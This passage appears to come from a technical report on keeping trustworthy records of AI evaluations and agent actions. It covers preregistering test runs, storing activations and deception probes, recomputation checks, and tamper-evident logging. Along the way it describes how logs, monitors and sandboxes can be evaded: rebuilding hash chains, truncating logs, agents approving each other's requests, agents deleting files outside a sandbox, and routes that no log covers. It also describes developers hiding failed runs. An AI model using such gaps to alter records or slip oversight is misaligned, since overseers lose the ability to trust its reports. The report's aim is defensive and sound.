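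*Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and public database for evaluation results. It sensibly bars edits to accepted records and handles errors through separate corrections or retractions. Both LLaMA scores are in the database as valid records, with the difference in harness visible. However, the format has few compulsory fields, so that it can include older results with missing details. Transcripts are optional, and the automatic checks test whether a record is correctly formatted, not whether it is true. The format organises evaluation records well, but a safety rule would have to make more of the fields compulsory.

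### Runs that nobody reports

A developer can also mislead readers by leaving out whole runs. Suppose its policy requires extra safeguards if a model scores above 50% on a cyberattack test. The score varies with the prompt and other settings, and each combination independently has a 10% chance of giving a score below 50%. If the developer tries 20 combinations, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one low score. It can then report only that score.

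Checking the reported run for changes won't reveal that the tester left out the first 19 attempts, because the reported run wasn't altered. The tester may have had no bad intent and may sincerely believe that something was wrong with those attempts.

Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency to let a number mentioned earlier pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. Running an extra version takes only seconds and costs pennies. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse, so a researcher could have found support for almost any conclusion.

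Her simulation concerned behavioural experiments, for which researchers write their own prompts and choose their own measures. A benchmark with fixed questions leaves fewer choices. Many safety tests fall in between, because testers may fix the tasks but still adjust the prompts and tools to get the model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues also describe developers that report only results obtained with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

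Registering runs before they start makes this kind of omission visible. The tester sends an entry like this one to a registry that it can't edit:

`2026-10-07T08:00Z | test 0231 v4 | build 5.2-rc1 | tools on | 6 runs | 2M tokens each | cheating = fail | grader v3`

After the runs, the tester adds the results or the reason for stopping. If the registry has 20 entries for a test and the safety report gives one result, a reader knows that 19 results are missing. The registry can't supply the missing results, so the developer still has to keep and protect the transcripts.

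Researchers could get around this by trying many versions of a test in private and registering only the one that gave the result they wanted. Vaccaro's template includes a disclosure of how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but this depends on their honesty. A developer could instead configure its systems so that a test can't start without a registration number. An auditor could also compare the registry with an independent record, such as the model server's log. If the registered runs account for 2 billion tokens but the server processed 9 billion for the test team, the auditor should ask the team to explain the other 7 billion.

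*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a neater solution, which is to register a test before the model exists. The researchers first tried their method on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the full procedure and the criteria for which future models would count. The first eligible release, Grok 4.20, was the main test, and five later models were follow-ups. The researchers couldn't have tuned the procedure to these models, because none had been released when they registered it. A developer testing its own model can cheat more easily, because it can practise on earlier checkpoints, but it could still register its test and exclusion rules before training ends.

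A registered plan can still be changed. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, so a rule that forbade restarts would be unworkable. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered study of prediction models, logged 147 amendments to its own plan, kept every negative result, and disclosed four defective launches that it had halted and redone. The registry needs to show when each change happened, because "restart any run that crashes" is much less suspicious if the tester wrote it before the first crash.

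A registered rule can still be a bad one. METR's rule on cheating was its standard method before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody can reasonably accuse METR of choosing the rule to get 11.3 hours. But that figure may still understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on.

Registration remains mostly voluntary. *Reproducibility* (2025) found that publication venues for AI research did not require it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on evaluations, asks whether the designers publicly registered their plan, including the criteria for excluding tasks, before building the test. *STREAM* asks developers to state what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. Both apply to the published report, so they help only if the developer chooses to use them.

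Outside evaluators may hold the only transcripts of their tests, as section 2 noted. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight AI companies, Anthropic's outside evaluators use settings under which the company retains no data, and Google DeepMind neither logs nor retains its outside evaluators' inputs and outputs. In such cases, the evaluator could give the developer a fingerprint of the transcripts on the day the test ends. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the questions, but the developer could use it to prove any later change to the transcripts.

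### What activations are for, and how much space they take

The records discussed so far contain what a model read and wrote. Activations, the numbers inside its layers, can sometimes add information that the text lacks, as they did when Anthropic investigated episodes of concealment by earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Safety researchers use activations in three main ways.

A probe is a small program trained to recognise one pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to appear when the model is lying. It reads the activations at one or more layers and produces a score. Interpretability research is broader and studies what the patterns mean and how they lead to the output. Monitoring applies probes to a running system, so that a high score can trigger an alert before the system acts.

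An agent could write a harmless explanation for opening the payroll file while a probe for deception gave a high score. That would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that the agent was lying, because a probe can respond to something that accompanied lying in its training examples, such as talk about lies.

Storing the activations themselves takes an enormous amount of space. Suppose the coding company's model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes a number, one token takes up:

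80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes

The company's agent writes 10 billion tokens a day, so its activations would fill about 13 petabytes a day, more than 300,000 times the size of the text. This estimate counts one set of numbers per layer for each token the agent writes. It excludes the tokens the agent reads and the many other intermediate numbers the model computes. One 4-byte probe score per written token takes 40 gigabytes a day, about the same as the text.

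### Four ways to keep them

| Option | Approximate storage | Can someone ask new questions later? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store all activations | 13 petabytes a day | Yes | Cost |
| Store those around alerts, if 1 response in 1,000 raises one | 13 terabytes a day | Only about those responses | Misses whatever raised no alert |
| Store probe scores and the probe's version | 40 gigabytes a day | No | Depends on having had the right probe |
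| Store what someone needs to recompute them | 40 gigabytes a day for replies, plus inputs and each model version | Yes, while the model can still run | Recomputed values differ slightly |

Storing everything is realistic for a short test but hardly for a large service. The stored data would also be worth stealing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) links read access to a model's internals with the risk that an outsider learns enough to build a similar model.

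Storing only the activations around alerts takes much less storage, but the alert has to come quickly because the company must hold all recent activations until it knows which ones to keep. Ten minutes of activations would take up about 91 terabytes, and nine days, as long as OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, would take up about 118 petabytes. This option also makes the alert threshold more important, because anyone who raises it prevents both the alert and the saving of activations that might have shown the alert was justified.

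Probe scores are small enough to keep for every token. To interpret them later, the company also needs the probe, the layer it read, the alert threshold and the model checkpoint, since a probe trained on one checkpoint may give inaccurate scores on another. A simple probe, which multiplies each of the layer's 8,192 activation values by a weight and adds up the results, occupies only about 33 kilobytes. But if researchers build a better deception probe in June, they can't apply it to scores saved in March, because a probe needs the activations as input.

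The last option is to recompute the activations when somebody needs them. The company would have to keep the full input to the model, the text it produced, the checkpoint, the settings and the software version. A model of this shape might have 70 billion parameters, so its checkpoint would take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. The company would store the checkpoint only once for each version of the model, however many responses that version gives.

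Recomputing is also faster than the original run because the text already exists, so the model can process many tokens at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the speed-up at three to five times in *DiFR*. Redoing a whole day's traffic would still take a lot of computing, but the company that runs the model should be able to redo the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied after the Hugging Face attack.

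The coding company's best choice is probably to keep probe scores for everything, along with what it needs to recompute any run. Its existing records cover most of what recomputing requires, since it stores the text of every run and protects at least a fingerprint of each response. It could also store full activations for the release tests in which researchers relied on them.

### Why the recomputed numbers differ

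Large language models often give different answers when they repeat the same calculation. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions changes between runs. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size, which varies with how busy the server is, affects how the software divides up the additions. A user who sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight can therefore get different numbers, even though the server would give identical results for two identical batches. Differences in hardware and software versions can have the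 same effect.

Most of these differences are tiny, but they can change the text if two tokens are almost equally likely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen-3-235B, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. Once two outputs differ by one token, the model chooses each later token based on different text, so the outputs can become very different.

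Someone checking a record should therefore feed the recorded text back into the model instead of asking it to write the text again. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with the same random seed (the starting number for the random choices), more than 98% of tokens matched. *MarginGate* (2026) found that tokens rarely changed, and detected no drift before the first change in the internal values a model stores for later tokens. It studied fairly small open models that always took the most likely token, so the result may not apply in other settings.

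Even a 99% match rate is too low for a rule that requires every token to match. If each token independently has a 1% chance of differing, an honestly reported response of 1,000 tokens has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of matching in full. Ordinary fingerprints have the same problem, because changing the last digit of a single activation changes the whole fingerprint. They can still protect the company's stored activations and scores, but they can't confirm that recomputed values are close enough to the stored ones.

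A workable check measures the size of the difference. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score, adds random noise determined by the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker repeats this calculation on the recorded text and works out:

margin = total for the checker's top token − total for the recorded token

If the totals are 12.40 and 12.38, the margin is 0.02, and rounding could easily have swapped the two tokens. If they are 12.40 and 7.10, the margin is 5.30, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. Karvonen and colleagues compare the average margin over many tokens with a threshold. They set the threshold by measuring margins in runs they know to be honest, on all the types of hardware they consider acceptable. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

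The tolerance has to be wider if the checker doesn't know which hardware produced the record. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues had trouble detecting a small change in the randomness setting when the honest runs came from two types of chip, but they did much better when the checker used the same setup as the original run. Recording the chip type and software version therefore takes little effort and makes stricter checks possible later. The tolerance also has to allow for some false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 checks of honest records would flag about ten, so a flagged record needs a second check before anyone treats it as evidence of tampering.

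The average margin is better at detecting a wrong model than at detecting a small edit. If somebody changes only the payroll file's name in a long agent transcript, a few large margins may barely change the average, so the checker should also look at the largest ones. Recomputation works only for text the model generated, so it can't directly show whether somebody altered the user's request or the contents of a file.

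Probe scores need a tolerance too. Suppose the company recomputes a large set of known responses and finds that 99% of the scores come within 0.01 of the originals. A stored score of 0.805 and a recomputed score of 0.797 are then consistent, even though only the stored score is above the alert threshold of 0.80. If the stored score is 0.41 and the recomputed score is 0.91, the two are inconsistent, and the company should look for an edited record, a wrong checkpoint or a wrong version of the probe.

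Developers can also prevent much of the variation. Thinking Machines recommends software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though the results are identical only with the same hardware and software. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, then checks them by replaying short stretches in a fixed way before releasing them to the user. *MarginGate* rechecks only the near-ties, which were about 19% of steps for one model and 15% for another. These methods require some extra computing, which is easier to justify for release tests than for a whole service.

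Companies can also store a compact summary of the activations that tolerates small differences. Karvonen and colleagues report that such schemes typically need 5 to 20 bytes a token, which would be 50 to 200 gigabytes a day for the coding company, and that their own version needs 25% to 75% less than earlier ones. The summary can show that a text and a set of activations belong together, but not that the model wrote the text, because someone could invent a harmless reply, run the model over it and save the matching summary. It is harder to pass the margin check with an invented reply if the seed is also protected, because the reply is unlikely to fit the random choices that the seed determines.

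### Access to activations without a duty to keep them

None of the laws and standards in section 2 expressly requires a company to keep activations. The EU code comes closest, as it calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access to a model, access that can include the model's activations during a test.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to make "appropriate" more definite with three access levels. These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels in section 3, despite the similar abbreviations:

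- AL1: evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, and they receive minimal information about the model.
- AL2: they also get limited access to the model's internals, which can include some activations, and substantial information such as how the developer ran its own tests.
- AL3: they get full access to activations and other internals, and comprehensive information, including full internal evaluation reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

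Hurel and colleagues use the same levels, placing read access to selected activations at AL2 and to all internal states at AL3. Neither framework specifies how long developers must store activations. In practice, access seems to have been more limited. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which covers 2025 models such as GPT-5, no company's entry mentions giving activations to outside evaluators.

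The levels still affect what to keep. An AL3 evaluator who arrives in September can compute new activations for a March run only if the developer still has the March checkpoint and the full input. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to a model after a newer version replaces it, so they can repeat earlier tests. METR lacked this access after the Hugging Face attack. A rule-writer who wants investigators to have activations would therefore get more from requiring developers to keep old checkpoints runnable, at 140 gigabytes a version in this example, than from requiring them to archive 13 petabytes a day.

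## Matching the strength of protection to the record

An old checkpoint or transcript helps an investigator only if nobody has swapped or edited it. The protection a company needs depends on who might tamper with the record. A password keeps out a curious employee, but it doesn't stop the administrator who sets the passwords or a company that wants to alter its own records.

A rule can assign each record one of three levels of protection, each of which includes the measures of the level before it:

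- Restricted: only named accounts can change or delete the record, and the agent's account is not one of them.
- Sealed: the developer also stores the record so that a later change leaves a detectable mismatch, but the developer holds everything needed to check it.
- Anchored: an outside party also holds a short proof of what the record contained at a given time.

| Possible tamperer | Restricted | Sealed | Anchored |
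|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, employee or agent with an ordinary account | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Anyone with an administrator's powers | Not stopped | Detected, unless they also control the keys or the checking program | Detected for entries older than the last anchor |
| The company itself | Not stopped | Not stopped | Detected for entries older than the last anchor |

A restricted log could probably meet the basic wording of NIST's AU-9 while leaving its administrators free to edit it.

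Restrictions have to cover deletion as well as writing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested a sandbox that confined an agent to its working folder on a Windows machine. The sandbox blocked writes everywhere else, but blocked deletions only on the drive containing that folder. In one of 66 test attacks, the agent deleted a decoy file on another drive, and the system reported success without warning. A log moved to a second drive for safety could have been lost the same way.

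Telling the agent not to tamper with the log is a poor substitute for restricting its account. In the same paper, three language models told to require approval before any dangerous action still permitted 78% of the dangerous actions in the test. That figure counts a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request.

### Hash chains

A sealed log usually relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same result. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

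h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, such as zero.

Real fingerprints are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simpler H, which multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds 17 times the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The entries are the three monitor scores from section 1, written as 12, 91 and 15. Somebody then changes the second score from 91 to 41.

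| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 204 | 12 | 204 |
| 2 | 91 | 871 | 41 | 021 |
| 3 | 15 | 256 | 15 | 906 |

The log stores the fingerprints 204, 871 and 256 beside the scores. A checker who recomputes them gets 021 at entry 2 instead of 871, and so knows that something has changed. If the tamperer also replaces 871 with 021, the mismatch moves to entry 3. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves the general point by working backwards from the end. If two different logs finish with the same fingerprint, at some step two different inputs must have produced the same output, which a sound hash function makes practically impossible.

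However, a tamperer who controls the whole log can replace 871 with 021 and 256 with 906, so that every fingerprint matches its entry and the false log passes. The log in *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens the work of AI agents in genome design, has this weakness. Its chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without full privileges, but anyone who controls both the log and the checking program can rebuild the chain. Adding a secret key to the fingerprint calculation helps only against people who don't have the key.

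Cutting entries off the end is even easier. Without entry 3, the log is still a valid chain of two entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log, and the chain alone caught all but the edit and the deletion at the final entry. A checker therefore needs to get the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from a place the tamperer can't reach.

### Anchoring the log outside the company

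To anchor a log, the developer regularly sends its latest fingerprint and entry count to an outside party. Suppose an auditor receives "3 entries, 256" at 10:00. The developer can still rebuild the chain at 11:00, but with a real hash function it can't make a false version end in the fingerprint the auditor already has.

A tamperer can still change entries written since the last anchor without being detected. If the company anchors every hour, for example, an entry from 10:05 is unprotected until 11:00. The anchor interval should therefore depend on how quickly the likely tamperer can act. An hour may be short enough if managers would have to meet before deciding on a cover-up, but it is much too long if an agent can edit a file seconds after writing to it.

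The outside party could be an auditor, a timestamping service, a transparency log (a public list that people can add to but not remove from) or a public blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log the operator controls may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, suggests a transparency log or a locked storage folder. A folder in the developer's cloud account would count as outside only if somebody else controlled the lock.

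*Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain because two organisations in a dispute may not have agreed beforehand whom to trust. It acknowledges that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if they have an agreed auditor. A safety rule can name the recipient in advance, which removes the main reason for using a blockchain.

The cost of blockchain anchoring varies widely between networks. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that anchoring every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures combine computing use measured on a test network with assumed fees. At one event a second, anchoring every 100 events leaves entries exposed for up to 100 seconds. Each anchor is the same size, so the cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of events. At $0.0023 an anchor, the coding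 company from section 3 could anchor its logs every minute for about $3.30 a day (1,440 × $0.0023).

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

An auditor who wants to check one tool call against an anchored chain also needs every entry between that call and the anchor, because each fingerprint depends on the one before. In a log of a million entries, that could mean reading hundreds of thousands of other customers' records. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four entries, the company would:

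1. Compute a fingerprint of each entry: A, B, C and D.
2. Combine them in pairs: AB = H(A || B) and CD = H(C || D).
3. Combine the results into a single fingerprint, the root: H(AB || CD).
4. Send the root to the outside party.

To prove that the third entry was in the log, the company gives the auditor that entry and the hashes D and AB. The auditor computes C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the anchored root, the entry was in the log. The auditor does not see any of the other entries.

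A proof for one entry among four needs two extra fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one entry among 1,048,576 (2^20) therefore takes 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked a proof in about 4 microseconds (millionths of a second).

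A Merkle proof shows that an entry was in the log when the company anchored it. An auditor who asks for every payroll read and receives three valid proofs can't tell whether there was a fourth read.

### Forward-secure keys

Many sealed logs attach a tag to each entry, which is a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the key never changes, a thief who steals it today can also forge yesterday's entries. A forward-secure system replaces the key after every entry and erases the old one:

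K_(i+1) = F(K_i)

The function F is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 1,000 finds key 1,001 and can forge entries from then on. The intruder would need key 990 to change entry 990 without detection, and that key no longer exists on the machine. An auditor who kept the first key can compute each later key in turn and check the whole log.

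*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, which uses this method and records the requests programs make to the Linux operating system, such as opening a file. An attacker often starts with ordinary privileges, so the operating system can record the first steps of the attack before the attacker has full control. Other loggers queue these entries before protecting them, and a quick enough attacker can edit the queue. Nitro tags each entry immediately, on the assumption that this takes less time than the attacker needs to gain full control.

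The tags need protection too. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored them unencrypted beside the entries, so an attacker could delete the recent entries and restore an older tag that matched the shortened log. Nitro encrypts the tags it stores, which prevents this attack.

A forward-secure log is sealed but not necessarily anchored. If the developer keeps the first key, it can recompute all the others and forge the entire history. The developer could give the first key to an outside auditor and keep no copy, but then the auditor could forge entries.

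### Write-once storage and separation of duties

Chains and tags can reveal that someone has wiped a log, but they can't restore it. Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a fixed date, and *Agent Flight Recorder* considers it sufficient for internal audits when combined with a hash chain. This storage can't protect entries before they reach it, and it offers little protection against someone who can shorten the lock or close the account. Some systems remove the delay before storage by using special hardware that stores each entry before the computer may continue, but this slows the computer. Locks can also conflict with duties to delete personal data (see section 7).

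Separation of duties means that nobody can both take an action and alter the record of it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* divides an agent's work among a planner that proposes an action, a policy gate that decides on it, an executor that carries it out and an auditor that reviews the log. Among a company's staff, the engineers who run the agent should likewise not administer its log, and the log's administrator should not hold the signing keys. Two people would then have to collude to falsify the log, but the company employs both and could instruct them to do so.

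Separating duties between AI agents is harder. According to an industry analysis quoted in the paper, agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If one agent runs the payroll job and another administers the log but accepts instructions from the first, their duties are barely separated.

### Events that never reach the log

Checking a log for changes can't reveal an event that nobody wrote to it (section 1). Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails A and B, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email C without approval and leaves it out of the log. The entries, signatures, chain and anchors are identical in both histories, so examining them can't show which one happened, and completeness has to be checked separately.

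Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries. If a log contains entries 1, 2 and 4, entry 3 is missing. This works only if the number is assigned before the entry can go missing. If the logger numbers entries as it writes them, an event it never received leaves no gap. If the gateway that lets tool calls through assigns the numbers, a call that passes the gateway but never reaches the log leaves a gap. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* reports gaps separately from altered entries, so an investigator knows whether to look for a missing record or an edited one.

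Accidental losses can be large. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that its own log lost 9.7% of records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.3% when eight did. A lock that allowed only one write at a time, along with forcing each record onto the disk, eliminated the loss but made writing about 4.5 times slower. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so counting them required a separate check. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, the earlier tamper-evident system QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%. A rule should therefore limit how many entries a logger may lose at peak load and specify how to protect the rest.

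A logger can also send a regular signal that it is running, perhaps an entry every ten seconds even when nothing has happened. Ten minutes without this signal then means a failure or deliberate suppression, while a lack of alerts may only mean that nothing happened. Each signal should include the current settings and the number of events since the previous signal, because a logger can be running normally while failing to record most of what it should. Anchors can serve the same purpose if the outside party watches for late ones, which *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends because an operator might delay an anchor on purpose.

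The most informative check is reconciliation, which means comparing the log with an independent record, as section 3 described. In a worked example by Zhao, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's record shows four from the same account. Comparing the two records in both directions finds entries that are missing from the log and entries that were invented. Even then, the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway record of which program sent each email would have settled this.

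Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered agent records with their outside ledger of what passed between the harness and the model and what the harness did to its environment. They found 33 records that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. In one set of runs, the model provider's copy of every call matched the ledger exactly, so a company that rents its model might be able to use the provider's records as an independent source.

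An agent can still evade reconciliation if it finds a route that neither source covers. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, as future work, running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider that its software is unmodified. This would make the gateway harder to disable but would not expose every route around it.

### Whether an action should wait for its record

If an agent deletes a customer's folder and the machine crashes before the log entry reaches the disk, the record of who deleted the folder is lost. The company can prevent that loss by making the agent wait to delete the folder until the entry is safely stored.

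Beshane measured how much waiting for the disk slowed the system on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. Without waiting, the median delay was 0.14 milliseconds and the system handled 27,193 requests a second. When it waited each time, the delay rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 242 requests a second. Adding workers did not raise that rate, because the system writes entries one at a time to keep them in order.

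For each request, the system returns a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached the disk. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, so the receipts also serve as proof held outside the company. But the disk could still fail, and someone with full control of the machine could replace the log with an older version.

The coding company's 10 million responses a day average about 116 a second. If each response produced a single entry, one such machine could just about keep up on an average day while waiting for every entry, but not at a peak of 300 a second. The company can reserve the wait for actions where a missing record would do the most damage: deleting a folder, sending money or changing a logging setting. A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters before these. Routine file reads and monitor scores can go ahead without waiting.

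Each risky action needs two log entries, because its result doesn't exist until afterwards. The agent should wait until the request is logged before acting, then log the outcome. An investigator who finds a request with no outcome will know that something went wrong after the request was logged.

The rule must also specify what happens if the log can't accept an entry. Beshane's system stops instead of skipping a number and continuing. This preserves the evidence, but it also lets anyone who can fill the disk halt the agent. That is usually acceptable for a coding agent, but stopping an agent that controls hospital equipment could be more dangerous than losing a record.

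### What recent systems cost

Zhao and colleagues presented Nitro at CCS 2025, a peer-reviewed security conference. The other four systems in the table are preprints, and only their own authors have tested them. Their performance figures warrant caution. Beshane discloses that an earlier published paper on the same system made performance claims that the released prototype did not reproduce.

| System | Design | Measured result | Main limits |
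|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro, by Zhao and colleagues | Forward-secure tags on operating-system events | 10 to 25 times better performance than other systems under stress, 2 to 10 times in ordinary use | Can't stop deletion; does not record an agent's instructions or approvals |
| Decision receipts, by Beshane | Numbered entries, signed receipts and Merkle trees | 0.14 ms per request without waiting for the disk, 16 ms with | One machine; whoever holds the signing key can show different people different histories |
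| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain anchors | 0.048 ms and 512 bytes per event, against 0.020 ms and 272 bytes for plain logging | Mostly synthetic events; can't show that the log is complete |
| *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | Four separate roles and a shared log | No lost records with up to eight writers, at 4.5 times the delay per write | One machine; assumes that the agent can't reach the log |
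| Fixed-size evidence, by Kao | One signed entry of constant length per event | 0.028 ms per event on one processor core | Synthetic events; no forward security |

Kao makes every entry the same length to protect privacy, because a long entry could otherwise reveal that an event involved, say, a medical scan. Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the design.

The systems ran on different machines and did different work, so their times aren't directly comparable, but sealing a log appears to take little computing time or storage. At 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes each, sealing 10 million events a day would take about eight minutes of computing and 5 gigabytes of storage daily. Waiting for the disk, keeping a second copy and running an independent source are likely to add more overhead. Only three of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined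 kept an append-only log, so most companies would have to add the protection themselves.

### A level for each record

The right level of protection depends on who will rely on the record and who would gain from changing it. If only the company uses the record, sealing is usually enough, because the company has little reason to deceive itself. If a regulator or auditor will use the record to judge the company, it needs an anchor.

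The table applies this to the coding company and adds some record types from section 4. "Anchored" here means anchored at least hourly, and more often for records the agent might reach. The daily fingerprint from section 1 would cover everything else the company stores.

| Record | Level | Reason | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release tests: transcripts, scores and settings | Anchored | The company gains most from changing a failed test | Compare registered runs with the model server's log |
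| Monitor alerts and reviewers' decisions | Anchored | They show what the company knew and when | Regular signal from the monitor |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | Anchored | Both the agent and the company may want to hide an action | Compare with the tool's own log |
| Approvals of risky commands | Anchored | A false approval inserted later would shift the blame | Store before the action starts |
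| Changes to versions, thresholds and logging settings | Anchored | One hidden change can alter the meaning of many other records | Store before the change takes effect |
| Clock and signing-key records | Anchored | Readers need them to trust the dates and signatures on everything else | Compare the clock with a public time service |
| Access to model weights | Sealed, with keys that the weights' administrators don't hold | The likeliest tamperers are intruders and insiders | Compare with the inventory of saved versions |
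| Network traffic | Sealed | The other party often has matching records | Compare with the other party's log where possible |
| Prompts, replies and written reasoning | Fingerprints sealed, full text restricted; both anchored after an alert | The full text is bulky and private | One fingerprint for every response |
| Monitor scores | Summary sealed, full series restricted | Single scores rarely change a decision, but a pattern might | Count the scores in each hour |
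| Activations outside release tests | Restricted, if kept | The company can usually recompute them from other records | None |
| Hardware temperatures | Restricted | They almost never affect a decision unless an auditor is looking for hidden computing | None |

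## How long to keep protected records, and what privacy law allows

A scheduled job can delete a log even after a company has sealed and anchored it. This isn't tampering, because the company chose the deletion, but investigators still lose the evidence. A company that expects trouble could set a short deletion period in advance and destroy evidence without breaking any rule against tampering. A specification therefore needs to state how long to keep each record, as well as which records to protect and how strongly.

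### Fixed periods and periods tied to harm

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. The six-month minimum is easy to check, but a company that deletes everything after six months could still break the law if its system's purpose calls for longer. Neither article specifies when the period starts. A rule could start it at the end of each run, so that nobody deletes logs from the start of a long run while the agent is still working.

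The draft European logging standard from CEN bases the retention period on the type of harm. The provider must first consider whether any hazardous situation it has identified could cause irreversible harm. If so, it must keep the logs "until the harm can be identified and attributed".

Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk AI system to rank referrals by urgency. On 10 January the system gives one referral a low score, and the patient waits. On 10 October a scan finds incurable cancer, and the doctors suspect they could have cured it if they had seen the patient earlier.

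The patient's medical record shows that the appointment was late. To find out why, an investigator needs the referral as the system received it, the score, the model version and the threshold for urgent cases on that day. The model may have made a mistake, somebody may have raised the threshold, or the scanned letter may have been missing a page. If the hospital deletes its logs after six months, it deleted this evidence on 10 July, three months before anyone had a reason to look for it. Under the CEN draft, the hospital would have to keep the logs until 10 October, and then for as long as investigators took to attribute the harm. If that took three months, the hospital would have to keep the logs for a year in total.

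Under the CEN approach, the provider has to choose a retention period before it knows how long any particular harm will take to surface, so it can only estimate. For example, if half of all harms surface within four months, and half of the remainder in each further four months, about 35% take more than six months to surface, 12.5% more than a year and 1.6% more than two years. The provider could write down its estimate, the evidence for it and the resulting retention period so that an auditor could check them.

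Readers may also disagree about which harms are irreversible. A job applicant rejected by a biased system can apply elsewhere but has still lost the chance at that job. The draft's test covers only hazardous situations that the provider has identified, so records of an unforeseen harm may get no extra retention time.

ASTM's *Standard Specification for Audit and Disclosure Logs for Use in Health Information* ties the retention period to another record, so no one has to estimate it. Audit data must be kept for as long as the medical record it relates to, and normally for at least ten years. A company should likewise keep the supporting records from section 3, which cover model versions, clock changes and signing keys, for as long as it keeps any log that can't be interpreted without them.

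### What data protection law requires

Full traces can contain a lot of data that people would not want kept. The hospital's log holds health data, the invoice agent's trace could hold 212 rows of salaries, and the coding company's traces hold customers' confidential code and any passwords the agent found in it. A store of such data is an attractive target for thieves, and sealing it doesn't stop them from copying it.

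The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes three duties that matter here:

- Minimisation: a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose.
- Storage limitation: it must erase personal data, or make it anonymous, once it has achieved the purpose and any legally required retention period has ended.
- Erasure: it must respond to people's requests to delete their data, and delete it unless an exception applies.

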